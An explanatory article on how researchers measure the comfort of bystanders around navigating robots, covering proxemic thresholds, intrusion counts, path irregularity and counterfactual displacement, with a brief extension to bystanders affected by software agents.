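# Measuring Bystander Comfort: From Robots Moving Among People to Software Agents

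## What does it mean to measure a bystander's comfort?

Social robot navigation is the part of robotics that deals with robots moving among people in places such as hospital corridors, shopping malls and pavements. Many of the people these robots meet aren't using them and are on their way somewhere else, with the robot in or near their path. For two decades researchers have tried to measure whether these people mind.

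A single scene contains most of what researchers measure when they study a bystander's comfort. A delivery robot drives along an office corridor wide enough for two, and a woman walks towards it. She shifts towards one wall, the robot slows and keeps to the other, and they pass. A tracking system can log the distance between them many times a second, as well as both paths, including how far she stepped aside and whether she slowed down. A camera can film her face, and a researcher can ask her afterwards how the encounter went for her.

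*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, by Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (preprint 2023, journal 2025), describes almost the same scene as a standard test called "Frontal Approach". The robot succeeds if it gets to the other side without a collision, and fails if it hits the person or runs out of time. The paper lists comfort and politeness separately, as matters of quality. They need a separate entry because a robot can meet every criterion of success and still leave the woman rattled.

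### Bystanders and users

The woman is a bystander, someone the robot affects but who neither uses it nor gave it its task. The colleague waiting for the parcel is a user. Francis and colleagues observe that a passer-by may care mainly about discomfort as the robot goes past, while the recipient of a package cares whether the robot completes its task. A robot that hurries may please the recipient and annoy the passer-by, so users' satisfaction scores are poor evidence of how comfortable people in the corridor are.

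The field has used the term "bystander" since at least 2002, when Scholtz's *Evaluation Methods for Human-System Performance of Intelligent Systems* distinguished five roles that people can have towards a robot: supervisor, operator, mechanic, teammate and bystander. Scholtz expected supervisors, operators and mechanics to have a display with information from the robot. Bystanders would have no display, but they would still need some idea of what the robot will do because they share its physical space. Scholtz designed an experiment for this role using a robot dog. Some of its behaviours suited a dog, such as playing with a ball, and others did not, such as singing. Participants had to identify which of their own actions produced which behaviour. This tested whether people understood the robot, not whether they felt at ease near it.

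Later authors use other names for much the same people. In *The Forgotten in HRI* (HRI is human-robot interaction), Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues (2020) proposed "incidentally copresent persons", and called them an often-forgotten group in a field that had worked mostly in laboratories. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) list passers-by, bystanders and incidentally copresent persons together as people whom robots meet in public besides their primary users. The boundary between bystanders and users is not sharp. *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, a 2025 field study of urban robots, defines bystanders as people with no prior intention to engage with the robot, but focuses on how they might help when it is in difficulty. Someone who stops to help becomes more like Scholtz's teammate, and will report a different experience from someone who walked on.

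### What comfort is, and what it leaves out

The usual definition of comfort comes from a survey of 2013, by Kruse, Pandey and colleagues, in *Human-Aware Robot Navigation*. They sorted the research by what it tried to improve, and arrived at three goals:

- Comfort is the absence of annoyance and stress for people in interaction with robots.
- Naturalness is the similarity between robots and humans in low-level behaviour, such as speed or the shape of a movement.
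- Sociability is adherence to explicit cultural conventions, such as walking on the right in a corridor.

"Interaction" here means any change in a person or a robot that follows from the presence of the other, so the woman in the corridor interacts with the robot even if it only distracts her.

The three goals often go together, but a robot can meet one and miss another. It might keep to the correct side on a smooth, humanlike curve and still unsettle a bystander with its speed. In hallway experiments by Pacchierotti and colleagues, which Kruse and colleagues review, people generally felt better when the robot passed farther from them, but a few times they judged a large distance unnatural.

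Comfort also differs from safety, since a robot can feel dangerous even when it is in no danger of hitting anyone. Kruse and colleagues cite a study by Shi in which a robot drove at people and reliably stopped half a metre short, yet the people felt unsafe. A motion that feels safe can also end in a collision. Not every author separates the two concepts. Gao and Huang's 2022 review of 177 papers, *Evaluation of Socially-Aware Robot Navigation*, defines discomfort as the annoyance, stress or danger that the robot's presence causes, and treats physical safety as part of it. A reader comparing two studies of "discomfort" therefore has to check whether either measure includes near-collisions.

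Kruse and colleagues define comfort as the absence of annoyance and stress, so it has a ceiling. A measure that strictly follows this definition will give the same score to a woman who barely noticed the robot and a woman whom it cheered up, because neither was annoyed or stressed. Kruse and colleagues observed that research on comfort is good at finding and removing behaviour that clearly bothers people, but struggles where nothing is clearly wrong and something better might be possible.

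Francis and colleagues' definition of a socially navigating robot leaves room above that ceiling. Such a robot achieves its own navigation goals while adjusting its behaviour so that the experience of those around it "is not degraded or is even enhanced". Judging this requires a baseline, and the natural one is what the woman's walk would have been like with no robot in the corridor. If she was already late and irritable when she turned the corner, her frown is not evidence against the robot.

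The same paper also has a second wording, in which the robot reaches its goals while enabling others to reach theirs. The two wordings would call for different measurements. A stopwatch is enough to check whether the woman got to her meeting on time, but not whether the encounter spoiled her walk, which depends on her experience.

Francis and colleagues make the definition usable by breaking it into eight principles: safety, comfort, legibility, politeness, social competency, understanding of other agents, proactivity and appropriateness to the context. They use "comfort" in the same sense as Kruse and colleagues. A robot contributes to comfort by keeping its distance, not cutting people off and moving naturally, and detracts from it by travelling at an unsuitable speed, moving jerkily or moving its head unexpectedly. Politeness means respectful and considerate behaviour, both physical (not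 cutting people off, which also affects comfort) and communicative (saying "excuse me").

The two principles overlap, but politeness describes the robot's conduct, which an onlooker can judge from a video, while comfort describes the woman's state. In a narrow hallway, a robot may have to come close to her and may announce itself courteously as it does so. An onlooker would probably call that polite, but she may still have disliked it, and only evidence about her can show whether she did.

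### Surveyed and computed measures

Surveys of the field have found close to a hundred different measures in use. Francis and colleagues classify them in three ways, one of which is by subject. Some measures concern social matters such as comfort, some concern only navigation, such as the time the robot needs, and a few try to cover both. The other two classifications matter more here.

One difference between measures of comfort is where the number comes from. Surveyed measures come from people. They include questionnaires, which people may fill in on the spot or later. The term also covers sensor readings of a person's reactions, such as facial expression or heart rate. Computed measures (the paper's word is "algorithmic") are calculated from recorded data, usually the positions and speeds of robot and person. Some of these are hand-crafted, which means that a researcher wrote the formula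 from experience and intuition. A simple example is the smallest gap between robot and person. Others are learned metrics, which are models that researchers train on human ratings and can then use to score new behaviour without asking anyone.

The last distinction between measures is the period they cover. A per-moment measure gives a value at every instant, and a per-task measure gives one value for the whole encounter. We can classify the records from the corridor as follows.

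| Record | Where the number comes from | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between robot and woman at each instant | Computed, hand-crafted | Per moment |
| Smallest gap during the encounter | Computed, hand-crafted | Per task |
| Her facial reaction as the robot approaches | Surveyed, sensor | Per moment |
| Her rating of the encounter afterwards | Surveyed, questionnaire | Per task |
| Score from a model of other people's ratings | Computed, learned | Either, depending on the model |

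Combining per-moment values into one per-task value can hide brief moments that matter. Suppose the tracking system takes 100 readings over ten seconds. In 95 of them the robot is 3 metres from the woman, and in the other five, which cover half a second, it is 0.3 metres away. The average distance is about 2.87 metres, which looks generous, but the minimum is 0.3 metres, and that half second may be the only part she remembers. Francis and colleagues note that some moments of an encounter affect how social it was more than others. They suggest giving more weight to the periods that matter, or measuring how long the robot keeps its per-moment scores high, but both methods require somebody to decide what matters.

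### Why computed measures are proxies

Francis and colleagues treat people's reports of encounters they experienced themselves as the gold standard. Researchers still compute many measures, partly because studies with people are slow and expensive, and small ones give variable results that other groups may fail to reproduce. Some tests are also unsuitable for human participants. For instance, a researcher who switches off part of the robot's software to find out what it contributed may no longer be able to guarantee safety. Asking people about an encounter also changes it. The more often a researcher interrupts the woman to ask how she feels, the less her walk resembles a walk down a corridor. A formula avoids these problems, costs almost nothing to run, and gives the same output for the same input.

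Distance is easy to compute, but it is only a proxy for annoyance, which is hard to observe. The measure is only as good as the assumption that people mind more when the robot comes closer. Gao and Huang object that measures based on distance treat all people as identical, whereas the distance people actually keep depends on their relationships, their individual characteristics, the situation and the culture. Two people whom a robot passes at the same distance get the same score, even if one is reading her phone and the other is afraid of machines. Francis and colleagues say that hand-crafted measures are objective in what they compute, but not necessarily in how one should interpret the result.

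Researchers can check a proxy by collecting both kinds of measure on the same encounters and calculating how closely they agree. Until someone has checked the proxy in a similar setting, a good score is good evidence about how the robot moved but rather weak evidence about whether the woman was comfortable.

### Validity and reliability

A measure of bystander comfort can lack validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what it is meant to measure, or reliability, meaning that it doesn't give the same result when repeated.

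An anecdote in Francis and colleagues illustrates the first. Participants at their symposium described several robots that had a good record of avoiding collisions around their developers, but then collided with visitors. The likely explanation, which emerged afterwards, was that the developers had unconsciously learned to keep out of the robots' way. The collision count was accurate, but it was not a valid measure of how well the robots avoided people, because much of what it captured was how well the developers avoided the robots.

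A reliable question should get the same answer when the same person judges the same encounter again. The woman might watch a video of her own encounter and answer the question "How safe was the robot's motion?" with "somewhat safe", then watch it again a week later and answer "unsafe". If many people waver like this, the question is unreliable, and a difference between two robots' scores may be only noise. Researchers check a survey's test-retest reliability by repeating it to see whether the answers change. The results are harder to interpret with live encounters because people get used to robots. Francis and colleagues expect a person to react differently at the hundredth meeting than at the tenth, so a changed answer may accurately report a changed feeling.

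Computed measures are reliable almost by construction, but their validity is an open question. Asking people measures comfort much more directly, but the answers vary with the wording of the questions, the participants' mood and who is chosen to take part. Neither kind of measure can therefore replace the other.

### Bystanders of software agents

A software agent is a program, today usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by acting on other systems and people. It has bystanders too. Suppose a man tells his agent to get him an earlier dental appointment. The agent exchanges a few messages with the receptionist and takes the last free slot on Thursday. An hour later another patient looks for a Thursday slot and finds none. The agent has affected both the receptionist and the other patient, though neither of them uses it or gave it the task. Their situation can differ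 in three ways from that of the woman in the corridor.

A software agent's bystanders may be remote. When an agent contacts a receptionist by message, there is no physical distance to measure and no camera to record her face. Scholtz defines a bystander as someone who shares the robot's physical space, which would exclude her.

Bystanders may not know that an agent was involved. The other patient sees a full calendar and does not know that anything happened. The receptionist knows that something happened, but if the messages read like the man's own, she does not know that an agent caused it. A questionnaire about the agent would make no sense to either of them.

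Perhaps nobody ever asks bystanders whether they are comfortable. A researcher in the corridor can see whom to stop, though most people who pass a robot are never asked. The man with the appointment has the receptionist's address but little reason to ask her, and he couldn't identify the other patient if he wanted to. Even a receptionist who knows she is writing to a program may resent it without anyone ever wanting to find out.

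## How are intrusions into personal space counted?

Many computed measures of comfort start from the distance between the robot and the person. An intrusion count is how often, or for how long, that distance falls below a chosen threshold. The count is easy to calculate from tracking data, but the threshold is harder to choose. Researchers usually borrow it from an anthropologist's study of the distances Americans keep when they talk to each other.

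### Hall's four zones

In *The Hidden Dimension* (1966), Hall described four zones of distance around a person. In his early method, the linguist George Trager stood still while Hall spoke to him from various distances, and they measured how far apart they were whenever they agreed that Hall's voice had changed. They identified eight distances, which Hall later reduced to four.

| Zone | Hall's distances | In metres | Typical use |
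|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate | Up to 18 inches | Up to 0.45 | Embracing, comforting, whispering |
| Personal | 1.5 to 4 feet | 0.45 to 1.2 | Talk about personal matters, at about arm's length |
| Social | 4 to 12 feet | 1.2 to 3.6 | Impersonal business, casual gatherings |
| Public | Over 12 feet | Over 3.6 | Speeches and formal occasions |

These numbers came from observing and interviewing healthy middle-class adults, mostly natives of the north-eastern seaboard of the United States and many of them in business or the professions. Hall called the descriptions "only a first approximation" and wrote that they did not represent human behaviour in general, or even American behaviour. Noise, poor light and some moods bring people closer together. He also named groups with very different habits, including southern Europeans.

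Robotics researchers still use Hall's distances but mostly leave out his warning that they don't apply to everyone. *RESONATE* (Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues, 2026), a set of real-world tests for service robots, applies his boundaries to runs with 30 volunteers. All of them were Italian, and Hall would presumably have counted them among his exceptions. His zones also describe people who are interacting, and he held that the distance between them depends on what they are doing and how they feel about each other. Someone walking past a delivery robot is in a different situation from anyone in his sample.

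### The main formulas

Suppose that a tracking system records the distance *d* between the robot and the nearest person at regular intervals, that the run lasts *T* seconds, and that a researcher has chosen a threshold *ε*. The simplest measures are these:

- Minimum distance is the smallest value of *d* during the run. It needs no threshold, but it does not show how long the robot stayed close.
- The number of intrusions is how many times *d* drops from above *ε* to below it.
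- Time inside is the number of readings with *d* < *ε*, multiplied by the interval between readings.
- Share inside is the time inside divided by *T*.

Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics for Evaluating Social Conformity of Crowd Navigation Algorithms*, use the share and suggest a general threshold of 1.2 m, which they say can vary with location and culture. Trepella and colleagues report four shares, one for each of Hall's zones, and the minimum distance averaged over runs. *Metrics vs Surveys* (2025) uses the same measures and compares them with people's ratings.

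Francis and colleagues recommend a measure called "space compliance", or "personal space compliance" when the threshold is 0.5 m. The name is misleading because they describe the measure as the share of the run that the robot spends closer to a person than the threshold. A robot that never comes that close scores 0, and higher "compliance" means more intrusion. The 0.5 m threshold is close to the inner edge of Hall's personal zone, while the 1.2 m threshold that Wang and colleagues suggest is its outer edge. Two papers can therefore both report on "personal space" but disagree about whether a robot in most of that zone is intruding.

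With any of these thresholds, a robot at 1.19 m intrudes and a robot at 1.21 m does not. The roboticists Truong and Ngo proposed a graded measure, the social individual index. For a circular personal space it has the form

*I* = exp(−*d*² / 2*σ*²)

where *σ* sets the width of the space. The index is 1 when robot and person are at the same point, and it falls smoothly towards 0 as they move apart. According to *Socially reactive navigation models for mobile robots in dynamic environments* (2023), Truong and Ngo set 0.14 as the highest value compatible with comfort. A curve of this shape drops to about 0.14 at a distance of 2*σ*, so the limit is again a threshold, and whoever chooses *σ* has chosen it.

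The width need not be the same for everyone. In *Dynamic Social Zone based Mobile Robot Navigation for Human Comfortable Safety* (2016), Truong and Ngo adjust the space to a person's position, orientation, motion and hand poses. *Social Robot Navigation with Adaptive Proxemics Based on Emotions* (2024) uses a simulation to shrink the zone around a happy pedestrian to a diameter of 0.5 m and enlarge it around an angry one. The researchers assumed these sizes as inputs to the simulation. Hall had noticed that angry people move close to whomever they are shouting at, so researchers also need evidence on whether anger should enlarge the zone or shrink it.

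### One pass, several scores

A person stands still halfway along a 10-metre run. A robot drives past in a straight line, 0.7 m to one side, at a steady 0.6 m/s, and finishes the run in 16.7 seconds. The part of its path within a distance *ε* of the person is 2√(*ε*² − 0.7²) metres long. For a threshold of 1.2 m this is 1.95 m, which the robot covers in 3.2 seconds. For 0.8 m it is 0.77 m, which takes 1.3 seconds. The path never comes within 0.5 m of the person. The table also includes a second robot that takes the same path at twice the speed, and uses *σ* = 0.6 m so that the limit of the Gaussian index falls at 1.2 m.

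| Measure | Robot at 0.6 m/s | Robot at 1.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance | 0.7 m | 0.7 m |
| Time within 1.2 m | 3.2 s | 1.6 s |
| Time within 0.8 m | 1.3 s | 0.6 s |
| Time within 0.5 m | 0 s | 0 s |
| Share of run within 1.2 m | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Share of run within 0.8 m | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Highest Gaussian index | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Depending only on the threshold, this robot is counted as intruding on someone for a fifth of its run or not at all. The Gaussian index is similarly sensitive to the choice of *σ*. Reducing *σ* from 0.6 m to 0.3 m lowers the index's highest value from 0.51 to 0.07, well under the limit.

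Researchers use this freedom. *Socially-Aware Navigation* (2019) compares three ways of steering a robot past a person in a hallway and counts intrusions into personal space. One method kept an average lateral distance of 1.01 m. The paper sets the limit of personal space at 1.2 m but still counts zero intrusions for this method. A note under the results states the exception, but a reader who saw only the zero in the table would not know about it.

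Counting seconds also lets a robot improve its score by moving faster. The faster robot in the table halves its time inside every threshold, though few people would prefer it to rush past them. The share of time is unaffected by speed in the example only because the person stands still. If she walked towards the robot at 1 m/s, doubling the robot's speed would cut the time within 1.2 m from 1.2 to 0.9 seconds and raise the share from 7% to 11%.

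The share also depends on parts of the run that don't involve the standing person. If the slower robot waits ten seconds at its starting point, five metres from her, its share within 1.2 m falls from 19.5% to 12.2%, although the encounter is identical. A longer corridor lowers the share in the same way. Trepella and colleagues ran their tests in an area of 4 by 5 metres, where a robot can seldom be 3.6 m away from everybody, so their zone percentages can't be fairly compared with those from a long hallway.

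Researchers also differ over which points they measure the distance between. Wang and colleagues use the positions of the robot and the person, in effect measuring from centre to centre. Trepella and colleagues subtract the size of both bodies to get the gap between their edges. If the robot in the example is 48 cm wide and the person 42 cm, a pass at 0.7 m between centres leaves a gap of 25 cm, which falls in Hall's intimate zone rather than his personal zone. The slower robot spends no time within 0.5 m of the person if the distance is measured between centres, but about 2.1 seconds if it is measured between edges and both bodies are treated as round.

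### What the passing experiments found

A better way to set a threshold is to drive a robot past people at known distances and ask how comfortable they were. Pacchierotti, Christensen and Jensfelt (2006), in *Evaluation of Passing Distance for Social Robots*, did this with ten adults in a university corridor 2.5 m wide. A PeopleBot, a wheeled research robot, approached each person at 0.6 m/s and began to move aside when it was 6 m away, with a target lateral distance of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 m. Each person experienced each distance twice and rated their comfort from 1 to 5. The average rating was highest at 0.4 m, at 4.25.

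Pacchierotti and colleagues took this to indicate that people want robots to stay out of their intimate zone, but conceded that the results were not entirely statistically significant. The design can't really support that reading, because all three distances are smaller than 0.45 m. The study therefore compared deeper with shallower intrusions into the intimate zone and never tested a pass outside it. The average of 4.25 out of 5 also suggests that people were fairly content with a pass that a 0.5 m threshold would count as an intrusion.

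The five participants with a technical background, however, slightly preferred 0.3 m to 0.4 m (4.2 against 4.1). They tended to walk faster, and fast walkers found the wider manoeuvre slow. One participant complained that the robot "was paying too much attention to him".

Researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology later tested larger distances. In their first corridor study, comfort rose with distance up to about 80 cm, then levelled off without falling as the robot passed farther away. *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* (2022), from the same group, describes two more experiments. In the first of these, 32 people walked along a corridor 2.2 m wide while Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels, drove the other way in a straight line at 0.35 m/s. The passing distance ran from 50 to 130 cm in steps of 10 cm, and people rated their comfort on a seven-point scale. The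 average rating was 4.12 at 50 cm and 6.65 at 110 cm. From 90 cm onwards, another 10 cm made no significant difference.

The researchers point out that comfort changes gradually, so the data contain no natural cut-off. Requiring an average rating of 6, which they call an arbitrary choice, gives a distance of 80 cm between centres, or about 36 cm between edges. This distance also depends on the procedure. People gave an average rating of 6.19 while the distance was increasing from trial to trial, but 5.64 when it later decreased, probably because they were comparing each pass with the one before. Wording the question differently can also change the result.

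In these corridor studies people met the robot head on, but in *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human*, Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2021) had people stand still while a robot passed them on all four sides. Pepper passed 20 people at distances of 50, 70 and 90 cm, measured between centres, and a low industrial vehicle passed 21 others. The vehicle was wider, so the researchers added 10 cm to each of its distances to keep the gaps comparable. Both robots drove at 0.35 m/s, and participants answered one question about comfort on a seven-point scale after each of 24 passes.

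Distance mattered on every side, but personal space was not circular. With Pepper, the average rating was 5.47 for passes in front, 4.94 on the right, 4.69 on the left and 4.19 behind. Ratings for the vehicle followed the same order with smaller differences, from 5.36 in front to 4.87 behind. Some participants said they could hear the robot behind them, and even feel the floor vibrate, but could not see where it was going. A circular threshold scores passes at the same distance equally, whether they are in front or behind.

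Neggers and colleagues summarised the ratings with the curve

*C* = 1 + *a*(1 − exp(−*d*² / 2*σ*²))

where *C* is comfort and *a* is how far comfort can rise above the bottom of the scale. This is the bell curve of Truong and Ngo's index turned upside down, which makes it possible to check their limit against people's answers. For passes in front and to the sides, the fitted *σ* lies between 42 and 50 cm for both robots. Twice that is 83 to 99 cm, close to the distance at which ratings levelled off in the corridor. For a slow robot passing an adult in a Dutch laboratory, then, a threshold of 80 to 90 cm between centres has more behind it than either 0.5 m or 1.2 m.

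The index fits passes behind the person less well. For Pepper, the curve behind the person is narrower, with *σ* at about 36 cm, but it levels off at a much lower rating. At 70 cm, the fitted comfort rating is 4.3 behind the person and 5.7 in front. A Gaussian index that used only the two fitted widths would be lower behind the person than in front, indicating less intrusion even though people were less comfortable there.

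### What a fixed radius leaves out

Distance explains much of the comfort in these experiments, partly because the researchers held much else constant. The second experiment in *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* varied more. An industrial robot passed 22 walking people at speeds from 0.35 to 1.7 m/s and at distances from 60 to 120 cm, or overtook them at the two highest speeds. People were generally less comfortable at higher speeds, but a faster robot spends less time inside a given radius, so a count of seconds there would have improved as comfort fell. Being overtaken was also less comfortable than being passed (4.55 against 5.51), which agrees with what Neggers and colleagues found for robots behind people's backs.

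The slowest speed was an exception, since people rated 0.8 m/s higher than 0.35 m/s at distances of 80 cm and more. The researchers suggest that participants disliked waiting for the slow robot to finish, or could not see why it was moving so slowly when they knew it could go faster. Moving slowly near a person is not always considerate, and long exposure may be unpleasant. But a measure would have to weigh exposure against speed, which cannot be done by only counting the seconds a robot spends inside a radius.

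Location trackers in this experiment showed that when the set distance was 60 cm, people moved away from the robot and ended up almost 12 cm farther from it than planned. At the larger distances the deviation was 8 cm or less. The minimum distance in a log thus includes space that the bystander made, so it overstates how much room the robot gave. Bystanders can also feel ignored even when the distance is as large as the designers wanted. In a study by Pacchierotti and colleagues, the robot often drove straight on when participants had already stepped far enough aside, and one of them said that it "didn't take me into consideration".

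Direction matters in front of people too. Shi's robot, which unsettled people by driving at them and stopping half a metre short, would register no intrusions at a threshold of 0.5 m. To cover such cases, Wang and colleagues project a rectangle ahead of the robot and of each person, as wide as the body and with a length proportional to its speed. They then calculate the share of the run during which the robot's rectangle overlaps someone else's. A robot that heads straight for a walking person and swerves at the last moment scores badly on this measure even if it never enters the person's personal space. *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (2023) lists similar measures by Truong and Ngo, including an index of relative motion, which resembles the time left before a collision, and another for the direction from which a robot approaches.

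Groups need special attention because most people dislike it when someone walks through their conversation. Wang and colleagues argue that the personal-space measure largely covers this, since people in a group stand too close together for a robot to pass between them without intruding. Whether it does depends on the threshold. A robot that drives exactly between two people standing 1.6 m apart is 0.8 m from each, which is an intrusion if the threshold is 1.2 m but not if it is 0.5 m. Truong and Ngo have a separate index for groups. The formula of Wang and colleagues also counts only the nearest person, so a second spent close to five people counts the same as a second spent close to one.

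In a narrow corridor, a robot may be unable to pass a person without intruding on their personal space. If the corridor is 2 m wide, the robot 0.5 m wide and the person 0.45 m wide, and each keeps 20 cm from the wall, their centres are 1.13 m apart at the closest point, so every pass counts as an intrusion under the 1.2 m standard. Pacchierotti and colleagues considered it enough in such places for the robot to move as far to the right as it safely could. Hall saw people make similar allowances on crowded subways, where strangers stand inside one another's intimate zone and cope by keeping still and staring into the distance. An intrusion count from a narrow corridor is hard to interpret unless it is compared with the lowest count the corridor permits. Francis and colleagues therefore advise researchers to set thresholds for the context and report them.

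Some tasks require the robot to come close, and the distances people want then vary even more than in the passing studies. In experiments by Walters and colleagues, which Neggers and colleagues review, about 40% of participants were comfortable with a robot approaching to within 45 cm, while others preferred about 120 cm. Older people in a study by Torta and colleagues stopped a small humanoid at 160 to 180 cm. *Socially reactive navigation models for mobile robots in dynamic environments* notes that a somewhat higher Gaussian index can even be desirable, as a sign that the robot can get near enough to interact. A robot delivering a parcel has to enter the recipient's personal space at the end of the run, so a count meant for bystanders has to exclude the recipient.

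## What does the shape of a path show about consideration?

A robot can keep its distance from everyone and still be awkward to walk near, for instance because it weaves about. Researchers therefore also score the shape of its path. The usual score is path irregularity, the amount of turning away from the direct line to the goal. Biswas, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *SocNavBench*, a simulator for comparing ways of steering robots through crowds, define it as an average of angles. At each recorded point they take the absolute angle *θ* between the robot's heading and the direction of its goal, and over *n* points they calculate

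*PI* = (*θ*₁ + *θ*₂ + … + *θ*ₙ) / *n*

The result is in radians, and one radian is about 57 degrees. A robot that drives straight toward its goal scores 0, and one that drives directly away scores about 3.14.

In *Evaluation of Socially-Aware Robot Navigation*, Gao and Huang credit the measure to work by Guzzi and colleagues in 2013. They list it under naturalness rather than discomfort, but add that irregular paths can also make people nearby uncomfortable. *Human-friendly Robot Navigation in Dynamic Environments*, by Guzzi, Giusti and colleagues, argues that people can more easily tell where a robot is going if it moves as a person would. If they can't tell, they have to keep changing their own plans to get around it. This argument favors predictable paths, which need not be straight. When there is room, the robots in that paper take wider curves than safety requires, to stay out of people's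 personal space.

### A courteous detour looks worse

Suppose a robot's goal is 10 m straight ahead and two people are talking halfway there, one on each side of the direct line. If the robot drives between them, its path irregularity is zero. If it goes around them, through a point 5 m along and 2 m to the side, its heading is at first 0.38 radians off the direction of the goal. This angle grows to 0.76 radians by the detour point, because the goal is further to the robot's side as it advances. The robot then turns and drives straight to the goal, so the angle is zero for the rest of the path. The average over the whole path is about 0.27 radians, so the robot gets a better score for interrupting the conversation than for going around it.

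An intrusion count could reverse this ranking. If the two people stand 1.6 m apart, the detour stays about 1.1 m away from them, so with a threshold of 1 m only the robot that drives between them intrudes. Biswas and colleagues allow for such cases, writing that lower irregularity is usually better but that this can depend on other factors such as pedestrian safety.

Other versions of the measure give very different numbers for the same detour. *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions* (2024) sums the angles over all time steps instead of averaging them. This doesn't distort comparisons within the paper, where all simulations have the same length, but elsewhere a slower robot would score worse on an identical path. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) reports irregularity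 per metre of path, so that a long route does not score worse just because it is long. Cumulative heading changes are a different quantity, the total of all the turns a robot makes, regardless of where its goal is. The table assumes ten readings a second and a robot that starts out facing its goal.

| Measure | Straight through | Detour at 1 m/s | Detour at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean angle to the goal | 0 | 0.27 rad | 0.27 rad |
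| Sum of angles | 0 | 29 rad | 57 rad |
| Sum of angles per metre of path | 0 | 2.7 rad/m | 5.3 rad/m |
| Cumulative heading changes | 0 | 1.14 rad | 1.14 rad |

The mean angle and the heading changes can also rank two robots differently. Suppose a robot heads for its goal for ten seconds, but switches every half second between 5 degrees left and 5 degrees right of the direct line. Its mean angle is 0.09 radians, a third of the detour's, but its heading changes add up to about 3.4 radians, three times the detour's. Most people would find the detour easier to read, so the heading changes are probably the better guide for jittery motion.

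Corners also distort the mean angle. In an L-shaped corridor, the goal lies behind a wall, so every possible path scores badly for the first stretch. Some of the measured irregularity comes from the building, so only robots with the same start and goal can be compared fairly.

SocNavBench gives reason for caution in using path irregularity to rank robots. Biswas and colleagues tested three well-known steering methods and a simple planner that ignored pedestrians. On the 29 episodes that all four completed, their average path irregularity lay between 1.56 and 1.68 radians. The planner that ignored pedestrians scored 1.65 and ran into at least 60 pedestrians, while the most careful method scored 1.66 and had at most one collision.

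The reported angles are also hard to reconcile with the paper's definition. The planner that ignored pedestrians took paths only about 5% longer than the straight line. The robot travelled in the direction it faced, so its heading could differ from the goal direction by at most about 0.3 radians, averaged over the distance it covered. Pauses could raise the average, but given the robot's recorded speed it would stay below 1 radian. A robot pointing in random directions would average 1.57 radians, close to what the paper reports for all four methods. The calculation seems to have included something other than the defined angle, so the small differences between the methods are not worth interpreting.

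### Who had to give way?

All these scores describe the robot's path. A robot that goes straight down a corridor gets an irregularity score of zero because the woman coming the other way steps around it. If researchers apply the same formula to her path, with her own destination as the goal, her score shows whether she had to turn aside.

A person can also give way by slowing down or stopping instead of turning aside, and neither changes the shape of her path. Researchers therefore use two further measures of human motion. Average human acceleration rises when a person brakes, speeds up or swerves. The energy of human motion is the square of her speed added up over time, which for a steady walk equals speed multiplied by distance. It describes her recorded movement, not her metabolism, so it is zero while she stands still.

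The next table gives these measures for a person crossing a lobby. Her goal is 10 m away and she normally walks at 1.3 m/s. The last column gives the largest distance between where she is and where she would have been at the same moment without the robot.

| What she does | Path irregularity | Travel time | Energy (m²/s) | Largest displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks undisturbed | 0 | 7.7 s | 13.0 | 0 m |
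| Goes around, 2 m to the side | 0.27 rad | 8.3 s | 14.0 | 2.0 m |
| Halves her speed from the midpoint on | 0 | 11.5 s | 9.8 | 2.5 m |
| Stops for 3 seconds | 0 | 10.7 s | 13.0 | 3.9 m |

Path irregularity detects only the detour, which delays her the least. Energy goes up when she walks around the robot and down when she is stuck behind it, so a low value can mean either an easy walk or an obstructed one. Acceleration would detect all three disturbances but not how long each lasted. Only travel time and displacement are higher in every disturbed row, and both require knowing how she would have walked without the robot.

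### The path she would have taken

Path irregularity uses a straight line to the goal as its baseline for how an undisturbed person walks. Outside a laboratory, people pause at noticeboards and avoid one another, and the researcher doesn't know where they are going. The researcher could treat the last recorded point of a walk as its goal, but this fails if the robot made someone change her destination.

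The most direct alternative is to record people with and without the robot. Day and Karamouzas (2024) did this in *A Study in Zucker* with six graduate students, who crossed a lobby about 6 m square in groups of up to three. In some runs, a wheeled robot 42 cm tall drove among them. It either kept to a straight line at constant speed or used one of two methods that anticipate collisions and steer to avoid them. The researchers compared people's speed, travel time, safety and what they call path linearity, the sum of a person's deviations from the straight line between start and goal.

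In two of the four scenes Day and Karamouzas analysed, travel time differed significantly between the conditions but path linearity did not. A robot can therefore delay people without detectably bending their paths. Day and Karamouzas had expected the anticipating robots to disturb people less than the one that drove straight, but found no significant difference between the three. They suggest that people soon notice that the straight-driving robot won't react and make a small correction early, whereas a robot that tries to cooperate leaves them unsure what it will do. With six participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference, so this explanation is more of a hypothesis than a result. The comparison with an empty lobby is still a sound design that larger studies could copy.

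SocNavBench moves a simulated robot among replayed pedestrians, who were recorded when no robot was there. Biswas and colleagues use the recorded paths as the baseline, assuming they are the ones people preferred. The replayed pedestrians cannot react, so the simulator does not measure how far the robot makes anyone move aside. It records how close the robot comes to a pedestrian and how soon the two would collide if both kept going. A robot that scores badly on these measures would probably have made a real person move.

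Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *SACSoN*, estimate the displacement itself. They call it counterfactual perturbation, the difference between what a person does and what she would have done if the robot had not intruded. First they trained a model to predict where a pedestrian will walk, given her past path, the robot's past path and the robot's planned movements. They then run the model twice for the same moment, once with the robot's actual plan and once with the robot stopping where it is to give way. If *h*ᵢ and *g*ᵢ are the two predicted positions at step *i*, the perturbation over eight steps is

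*J* = (|*g*₁ − *h*₁|² + … + |*g*₈ − *h*₈|²) / 8

The formula compares positions step by step, so it detects when a woman slows down, even if her path stays perfectly straight. Squaring the distances gives one large displacement more weight than several small ones. If the robot displaces her by 0.1 m at all eight steps, the result is 0.01. If it displaces her by 0.4 m at two steps and not at all at the others, the total is still 0.8 m, but the result is 0.04. The formula therefore assumes that people mind one large displacement more than a series of small ones, which is an empirical question.

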